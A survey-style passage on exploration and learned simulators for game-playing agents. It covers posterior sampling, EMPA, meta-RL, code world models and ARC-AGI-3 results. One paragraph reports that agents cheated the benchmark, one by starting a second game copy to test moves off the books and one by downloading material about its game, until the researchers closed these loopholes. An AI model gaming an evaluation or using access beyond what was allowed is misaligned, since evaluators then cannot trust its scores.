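The agent's initial beliefs also affect how much reward it earns. On an infinite grid with rewards scattered by row and column, BAMCP earned less when the researchers swapped its assumptions about rows and columns. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out that BAMCP's beliefs cover only how actions change the state, and that it assumes the rewards are known. The example of the untried door fits this setting if the agent is unsure only whether the door leads to a room with a known reward. In an unfamiliar game, though,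 the agent often has to discover the rewards too. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same Bayes-adaptive formulation to handle uncertainty in a model learned from recorded data.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling takes less computation. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model from its beliefs, works out the best policy for that model, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) analysed this method for tasks with a limited number of states in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*.

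With the untried door, the agent has a 40% chance of drawing a model in which the door pays, and therefore of opening it, in the first episode. If it doesn't, it has the same chance in the second, and so on. The expected total over ten episodes is 6.4, close to the best possible 6.7. The agent falls short because it ignores how many episodes remain. It may leave the door unopened in the early episodes, when the information would be most useful, and first open it in the last episode, when the information is useless.

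Posterior sampling can lose much more when the agent could give up an episode to get information directly. Suppose exactly one of ten doors has a reward behind it, and a sign shows which one, but reading the sign uses up an episode. Every model the agent samples already specifies the right door, so the agent never reads the sign. It tries the doors one by one and takes 5.5 episodes on average to find the reward, rather than two.

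Osband and colleagues proved that the expected loss compared with the best policy, over T steps, is at most proportional to

τ S √( A T log(SAT) )

where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. But for 200 states, five actions and 100-step episodes, leaving out the constant factor, the bound is no better than assuming the agent earns nothing until about 60 billion steps. Posterior sampling did far better than such bounds in simulations, where it also beat a leading method that assumes unfamiliar actions are as good as the evidence allows.

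It's much harder to keep accurate beliefs when a task has too many states for a table. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that exploration is well understood for small tasks but that no generally efficient method works with neural networks. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves good guarantees for a broader class of tasks but leaves open how much computation its sampling step would take.

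Arumugam and Griffiths split the steps among three language models. The first summarizes what the agent knows and doesn't know, the second invents a task consistent with the summary, and the third acts as if that task were real. Their agent did better than other language-model agents at guessing a three-digit lock code and at *Wordle*. In a customer-service task, it did far better than the others only when the researchers made sure its initial list of possibilities included the real cause of the problem.

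The language models also had trouble planning when outcomes were random. In *RiverSwim*, swimming against the current often fails but eventually earns a reward of 1, while drifting downstream earns 0.005 immediately. With GPT-4o, Arumugam and Griffiths got poor results on a river of only three cells. With the stronger o1-mini, the agent matched ordinary posterior sampling, but it planned poorly again on a longer river.

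### Novelty bonuses

An agent can explore without any beliefs about possible models by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. A simple bonus is β/(1 + n), where n is the number of times it has tried the action and β is a constant.

Suppose the safe route is so familiar that its bonus is negligible. With β = 0.05, the door is worth 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the agent never opens it. With β = 0.5, the agent opens it once, and if it pays nothing, the remaining bonus of 0.25 is too small to justify a second try. With β = 1.9, the agent opens a worthless door three times, although it had nothing more to learn after the first. The bonus depends on how many times the agent has tried an action, which is only a rough guide to how much it could still learn.

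Guez and colleagues found that BEB, which adds such a bonus to the average model, needed a different setting for each task. They also note that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. A bonus for new states also helps less in a game with wandering monsters, because almost every state is new even if the player stands still.

### EMPA

An agent can explore more efficiently if it counts unknown rules instead of unfamiliar states. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, a three-part agent that does this for games like those in GVGAI.

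- The learner infers a game's rules in VGDL. It finds out how each type of object moves, what happens when two types collide, and what ends the game. With ten types of object, more than 10³⁷ sets of rules are possible, but the learner can work out most of the rules separately.
- The explorer sets goals for the planner. It wants to see every pair of object types collide once. It also tries to remove every object of a type, in case that wins the game.
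- The planner searches in the most probable set of rules, using a version of Iterated Width to drop repetitive states. It rewards partial progress and moving closer to objects that matter for its goals. It searches again when the player ends up somewhere unexpected or a dangerous object nearby does.

On the key-and-door level, this removes the need for a lucky first win. EMPA would walk to the key because it had never touched one. Picking up the key changes what the player carries, so the explorer resets its goals for the player's collisions. Touching the door then becomes a goal again, even if it did nothing the first time. EMPA would probably also step into a pit on purpose, but one death would teach it to avoid all other pits.

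Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and compared it with 300 people, who each played six of them. The games showed every object as a plain coloured block, so players couldn't recognise a key by its appearance. Efficiency was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure in 79 games, and higher than it in about two thirds of all 90.

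DDQN, an improved DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In *Zelda*, people and EMPA could finish all levels within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and failed to reach the fifth within a million. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration goals with random actions, EMPA failed completely in many of the games that require a particular series of steps.

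EMPA starts with a lot of built-in knowledge, however. Its input is a list of objects and collisions, while DDQN received images. It is also given information about which object the player controls and which objects are walls. Tsividis and colleagues built in further assumptions: there are only 14 kinds of collision effect, a collision always has the same effect under the same conditions, and a game ends when the number of some type of object reaches zero. They chose these assumptions to resemble what people bring to a new game, and say that the comparison with DDQN shows how much such knowledge is worth.

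The planner also had up to 24 hours per game, so EMPA learned from few real steps but used a lot of computation. It is not yet known whether this approach works when a game's rules can't be expressed in VGDL. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) identifies the restriction to VGDL as a limitation and writes models in Python instead.

### Training an agent to explore

An agent can also learn how to explore by practising on many tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning, each practice run consists of several episodes of the same task. The agent remembers the earlier episodes, and training gives its early actions credit for later rewards. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use a total of the form

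G = g₁ + λg₂ + λ²g₃

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards of three successive episodes and λ sets how much later episodes count.

If λ = 0, as in ordinary training, opening the untried door earns 0.4 on average and the safe route earns 0.5, so training discourages exploration. If λ = 0.6, opening the door and then choosing the better route earns 1.07 on average, while taking the safe route in all three episodes earns 0.98. Training favours opening the door whenever λ is above about 0.37.

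Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model this way and called the method LaMer. After each failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. These are the percentages of tasks solved within one and three attempts, compared with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method.

| | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, 3 attempts |
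|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| *Minesweeper* | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In *Minesweeper* and web shopping, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected from an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information. In *Sokoban* the whole level is visible, so the gain probably comes from not repeating failed plans. LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task it had not trained on, solving 81% and 50%, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary training. But training took about twice as long, because each episode can start only after the previous one ends.

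The reflections were more useful than complete records. The model solved 56.4% of *Sokoban* levels with only the reflections in memory, compared with 34.8% with only the records of its moves.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tested whether this skill carries over to different games. Its model was trained on five games, including *Wordle* and *Blackjack*, and then played two new ones, a maze game and *Mastermind*. In the third episode, an eight-billion-parameter version won 55% of mazes and 59% of *Mastermind* games. Ordinary training on the same five games gave 45% and 21%, and the untrained model did better than 21% on *Mastermind*. After a failed first episode in the maze, the model visited only slightly more new cells than the ordinarily trained one (4.7 against 4.1), so most of its advantage came from something else, perhaps better use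 of what it found. These runs lasted only three episodes, with at most nine moves per episode in the maze.

Training one network both to explore and to earn reward may be hard when the two goals conflict. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) trains two policies, one of which explores for a set number of episodes before the other takes over. The exploring policy gets credit for the reward the other policy earns afterwards.

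*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes what remains the largest experiment of this kind. Its agent, AdA, is a neural network that acts in a simulated 3D world based on screen images. Each task has rules, some of them hidden, about what happens when objects touch. Combining the wrong pair can make an object disappear and leave the player stuck until the next episode.

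AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six episodes per task. Training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. AdA learned with Muesli, so it acts from its policy without a search. On new tasks, it tried different combinations until one worked and then repeated the solution more quickly. It improved with more episodes on over 80% of test tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as fast as people did.

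AdA's skill still depends on what it practised. It failed a task that required using one object to move another, which had rarely come up in training. A larger pool of training tasks and a longer memory both improved its results.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

The newest language models can learn some games without this special training. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models text descriptions of 12 VGDL games, with colours in place of object names. As in ARC-AGI-3, the models were not told the rules, but they did receive general hints about how grid games work. Each model kept its past moves and reasoning in its input and had to win a level twice in a row to advance.

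Human players, who had a minute per level, solved 75% of the levels. The best language model solved 65%, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%. On the levels they won, most of the language models came closer than EMPA to the number of steps people took before their first win. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model, needed so much practice before winning that it was as far from the human figures as DDQN.

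The ranking changes once an agent has won a level. People then needed a median of 32 steps for another win, EMPA 34 and EfficientZero 40, while the language models needed between 45 and 88. Botos and colleagues found that some language models replayed their first winning route exactly, even after noting a shorter one in their reasoning. This was most common in the smaller models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. Some small models also replayed the route when other characters had moved, so they had stored the solution without using what they had learned about the game.

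## Language models that write a simulator and plan with it

A language model can store what it learns about a game as a program that predicts the result of each move, which researchers call a code world model. A planner can then search with this program as it would with a supplied simulator. Unlike EMPA's rules, the program doesn't have to be expressible in VGDL. A correct program makes no prediction errors that could compound, but a program that is missing a rule makes an error every time the rule should apply.

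### Writing, testing and repairing the program

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares for an unfamiliar board or card game in five steps.

1. It plays five games with random moves and records the states, legal actions, observations and rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reads these records and the rules in plain English. It then writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, calculate the rewards and detect the end of the game.
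3. The agent turns every recorded move into tests. The program has to produce the same next state, reward and legal actions as the real game did.
4. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a corrected version. This continues until every test passes or the budget of calls to the language model runs out.
5. The agent plays real matches by running MCTS in the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

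Suppose the first draft of the program for the key-and-door level doesn't account for the edges of the grid. In one recorded move, the player pressed "left" at the edge and stayed put, but the program predicts a cell outside the grid. The test fails, and the language model receives both positions. It then adds a check for the edges, which fixes the error on every side of every level.

A repair can also break something that worked. Lehrach and colleagues therefore keep the earlier versions. They choose which one to repair next much as UCT chooses moves, favouring versions that pass many tests and versions they have seldom tried to repair.

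The language model can also write a value function. There are no recorded values to test it against, so the agent generates several and picks one through a tournament. The value function clearly helped in one bargaining game, and Lehrach and colleagues also used one in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. In the other games, it made no noticeable difference.

Card games need one more function, because a player can't see the whole state. The language model writes code that guesses a hidden history of the game, such as which cards the dealer gave to whom. The agent tests each guess by running it through the simulator and checking that it leads to what the player saw. The planner then searches from many of these guesses.

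### Ten games against Gemini

Lehrach and colleagues tested the agent on ten two-player games, including four they invented so that the games could not have been in Gemini's training data. The agent's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the same rules and recorded games and chose its own moves. Over about 100 matches per game, the agent did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games.

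In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time. It was also about as strong as an MCTS player that searched using the game's real code, so relying on generated simulators seems to have weakened its play little, if at all.

The hidden-information games were harder. The exception among the ten games was Hand of War, one of the new ones. In gin rummy, the language model used all 500 of its calls, and its program still got more than a fifth of the test moves wrong. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring caused these errors, since it takes several steps with special cases. The agent still beat Gemini at gin rummy, largely because Gemini played very poorly and often forfeited by failing to produce a legal move.

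In those tests, the recorded practice games revealed the hidden cards. When Lehrach and colleagues removed that information, the programs became less accurate, but the agent still matched or beat Gemini in all five hidden-information games. The agent did better at Hand of War than before, perhaps because the language model could invent a simpler description of the state.

The agent wrote its program before the first match and never changed it, so it learned nothing from the matches. Lehrach and colleagues note that the agent could have updated the program after every move, but they fixed it in advance for efficiency. If the program had a wrong rule, the planner would keep making the same mistake from match to match.

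### Programs that pass every test and still lose

The tests come from random play, which rarely reaches some of the situations that a good planner does. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how much harm this can do in one of Lehrach and colleagues' new games, a chess variant on a 5×5 board in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, where the original game would be a draw.

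The added rule decides only about 2.5% of random games, but 28% to 43% of games between competent planners reach the 100-move limit, depending on the measurement. If the rule never comes up in the test games, a program that lacks it passes with 100% accuracy.

To measure how much the missing rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a simulator that omits it. An MCTS player that planned in this simulator had a win rate of 0.404 over 2,400 games against an MCTS player with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the full rules, the rate was 0.495, so the missing rule lowered it by 0.091. An incomplete program of this kind agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states its planner visited, so average agreement over states barely reflects the problem.

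Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 simulators from a description that left out the added rule. Nine passed all their tests, but the rule never came up in those test games. Their win rate was 0.345, compared with 0.499 for a player with the full rules in the same position, probably because the programs had other small faults as well. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed, and their win rate was 0.471.

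Let r be the rarity, which is the chance that one random game triggers the rule, and N the number of random test games. The chance that all N games miss the rule is (1 − r)^N, so

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and r = 2.5%, the expected harm is about 0.071 after 10 test games, 0.033 after 40 and 0.007 after 100. The rules that do the most harm when the simulator gets them wrong are therefore those that rarely come up in random play but matter in good play. Many games have no such rules. In *Connect Four*, Aguilar Martín tried adding five rules, and the ones that mattered for planning also came up in at least 12% of random games. In tic-tac-toe, a generated program that had passed its tests handled all 5,478 reachable positions correctly.

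More test games catch more bad programs but don't necessarily lead to good ones. The formula doesn't account for cases where the rule comes up and the language model still fails to write it, which happened often. In one experiment, Aguilar Martín gave the language models 54 examples of the rule in action and 12 rounds of repair. Accuracy stopped at 95.9%, and neither of the two models found the rule. In another, the models wrote 40 programs from 200 recorded games, which almost always include the rule several times, and none of the programs contained it. When the written description included the rule, a model got it right on the first attempt.

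Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules into code but don't infer rules from examples. The evidence comes from one rule and one family of models, and the models could read the examples they were given but couldn't try a move to test a theory.

Choosing better test games helps more than adding more of them. Aguilar Martín built Beacon, a tiny game with hidden information, and a simulator with a faulty function for guessing the hidden state. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the planner that relied on it then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. Aguilar Martín also proves that a program's errors can't reduce the win rate by more than the chance that the planner's search runs into one of them during a game, so an error in a part of the game that the search never visits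 does no harm.

The same thing can happen on the key-and-door level when nobody supplies the rules. If a random player wins one episode in 1,000, there is a 96% chance that 40 random episodes contain no win. A program in which the door does nothing would then pass every test, so the agent has to keep testing its program while it plays.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 requires this because the agent isn't told what the objects in a game are, what the actions do or how to win. At each turn, it sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Each game has several levels. The agent can restart a level it fails but can't return to one it has completed, so each attempt at a level is an episode in the sense used here.

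The benchmark's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, measures both how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs. For each completed level, it compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, then combines the results across levels and games. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than the baseline. Every experiment in the real game counts against the score but thinking does not, which favours agents that can test their ideas in a simulator of their own.

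ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has published 25 of the games as an easier demonstration set. It keeps the others hidden so developers can't prepare for them.

### Rodionov's agent

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's Codex, a language model that can edit files and run programs, write a simulator of each game while playing it. Codex fills in three Python files, which predict the result of each action, convert between the screen and the game's state, and plan a route to the goal.

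After every change, a program replays all the recorded moves and checks that the simulator reproduces each screen exactly. A simulator could pass this test by listing every recorded screen as a special case, but it would then be useless on the next level, so Rodionov's system keeps prompting the agent to replace special cases with general rules.

The agent carries out its plans through another program, which compares each real screen with the predicted one and stops at the first difference. Each planned move therefore tests the simulator, so the agent is likely to discover a missing rule in the situations where the rule matters. The agent also writes its own planner and can choose a search method that suits the game.

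The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29% with the older GPT-5.4. It attempted each game once, starting with an empty workspace. Results varied a good deal, and in one game GPT-5.4 scored 50% while GPT-5.5 scored only 9%.

Rodionov also had to stop the agents from cheating. In an early version of the test, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. This would have given it the forward model that the benchmark is designed to withhold. Another agent found out which game it was playing and seems to have downloaded material about it. Rodionov closed these loopholes and discarded the earlier results.

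### Is the simulator necessary?

Rodionov's first agent combined a simulator with simplification and testing, so it was unclear from its score which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions on the same 25 games. The first version only had to keep written notes about how the game works, and each later version added to the requirements of the one before. The second had to maintain a simulator and a planner, the third had to simplify its code regularly, and the fourth had to pass the replay tests. These are the average scores, in percent, at two settings for how long the model reasons.

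| | Notes only | Simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The language model affected the score more than the design did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the weakest setting to 73% in the strongest. Requiring a simulator without requiring tests raised the score in only one of the four settings and lowered it with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game.

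The version with tests came first in every setting, but in the strongest setting it beat plain notes by only 2.3 points. It also used about two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. It started with ready-made templates and checking programs, so the tests alone may not account for its lead.

With only one attempt per game, a single bad run can also shift the averages. In one game, the tested version scored 4.76% in the strongest setting, after scoring between 48% and 100% in the other three. (A score of 4.76% is 1/21, which is what the first of six levels would be worth if the levels had weights of 1 to 6. Later levels therefore seem to count for more.)

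In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting, both the notes-only agent and the tested agent completed all 183 levels. The human baselines for these levels add up to 17,135 actions. The notes-only agent used 10,111 and scored 96.0%, while the tested agent used 7,758 and scored 98.8%. At the next setting down, the tested agent again completed every level, but the notes-only agent left five unfinished. A tested simulator therefore still saved actions and let the model complete the levels with less reasoning, but it took more than three times as many tokens.

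The "notes only" agent could still write and run short programs at any time, and it may have simulated parts of a game that way. The comparison shows only that a strong model doesn't need to be told to maintain a complete simulator. GPT-5.6 also came out after ARC Prize had published the games, so its training data may have included them.

These results suggest that Aguilar Martín's conclusion that language models don't infer rules doesn't hold in general. GPT-5.4 belongs to the same family as the models in that study, and in Rodionov's tests it completed up to 12 of the 25 games without written rules. It could choose its own experiments and work for hours. The games were also designed for people to figure out by playing, while Aguilar Martín's rule applies only after 100 moves.

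### What carries over from one level to the next

Within a game, Rodionov's agents keep their notes, programs, recorded moves and conversation, even when they move on to the next level. After a failed attempt, the system prompts the agent to explain the failure and correct its model before trying again. The agents therefore learn across episodes without any change to the network's weights.

Each game starts with an empty workspace and a new conversation, so the agent keeps nothing from earlier games, such as a useful search program or a lesson about how such games tend to work. Only the language model's original training is common to all the games.

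Even within a game, agents don't always learn what they need. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to Rodionov's summary, some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that applied to later ones. Others noticed what an action did in one place but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for a familiar one that it resembled.

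Some other agents for ARC-AGI-3 use graph-based exploration, which records each state the agent has seen and where each action led. In a game without chance, this record is never wrong. But the key-and-door level has 200 states and five actions, so a complete record takes up to 1,000 transitions, and it is useless on a level where the pits are in other places. A program needs only a few examples of each rule and applies to every level, but its rules may be wrong.

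OPINE-World also writes programs, but it separates writing from acting. It tests each program against recorded changes in the game's objects, whereas Rodionov's agent has to reproduce the whole screen. Matching the whole screen can alert the agent to a small visual clue it has missed, but it can also waste effort on details that don't affect play.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema first identifies the objects on the screen and their state, then writes a program for how that state changes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% for the same model in ARC Prize's own test. With two Anthropic models, it scored 99%. Both Schema scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

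This gain cannot all be credited to the simulator, because the software around a model also determines what the model remembers, and that alone makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on.

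### Scores on held-out games

The hidden games are a better test of how agents cope with unfamiliar tasks. Chollet (2026) reported that when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July, the best verified score was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

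ARC Prize now reports two scores for each model. In the standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter test, the developer's software preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table adds the latest scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, presumably for the same hidden games.

| | Standard, % | Provider Adapter, % |
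|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The scores in the two columns differ because of what the agent keeps between moves. In the standard test, a model loses any reasoning it hasn't written down, much as basic MCTS discards its tree after each move. Keeping that reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than extra thinking did. With its reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 35.2% in the standard test and 96.7% with Provider Adapter. The highest setting raised the standard score only to 62.7%.

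At its highest setting with Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that could solve the games would need more exploration than a person. The computing for the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

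Even when Astra could not run code, it built something like a simulator in its notes, inventing a compact notation for each game's objects, their rules and its planned moves. ARC Prize also tested it in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and there it wrote its own simulators, search programs and planners. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against the real game. These are the same steps of writing, testing, repairing and searching that Lehrach and colleagues had programmed into their agent.

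Smaller models that run without internet access have also improved a lot. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The team had already won a midyear prize with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test their ideas with short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. They don't train the network on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many small design choices rather than any single component.

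### Games that involve chance

This approach suits ARC-AGI-3 unusually well because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. With no randomness, any wrong prediction of the screen means the simulator has an error. In most GVGAI games, a wrong prediction may only mean that a monster randomly moved a different way. Lehrach and colleagues handle dice and shuffled cards by treating chance as an extra player whose moves the program can replay. A GVGAI agent sees only where the monster went, so it would have to estimate the probabilities of the monster's moves from many examples, and an exact replay test could not confirm those estimates.

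Most results for language models on GVGAI-style games, such as those of Botos and colleagues, come from models that choose their moves directly. Lehrach and colleagues' method turns written rules like those in GVGAI-LLM's prompts into a simulator, but neither they nor Rodionov tested their agents on GVGAI's games.
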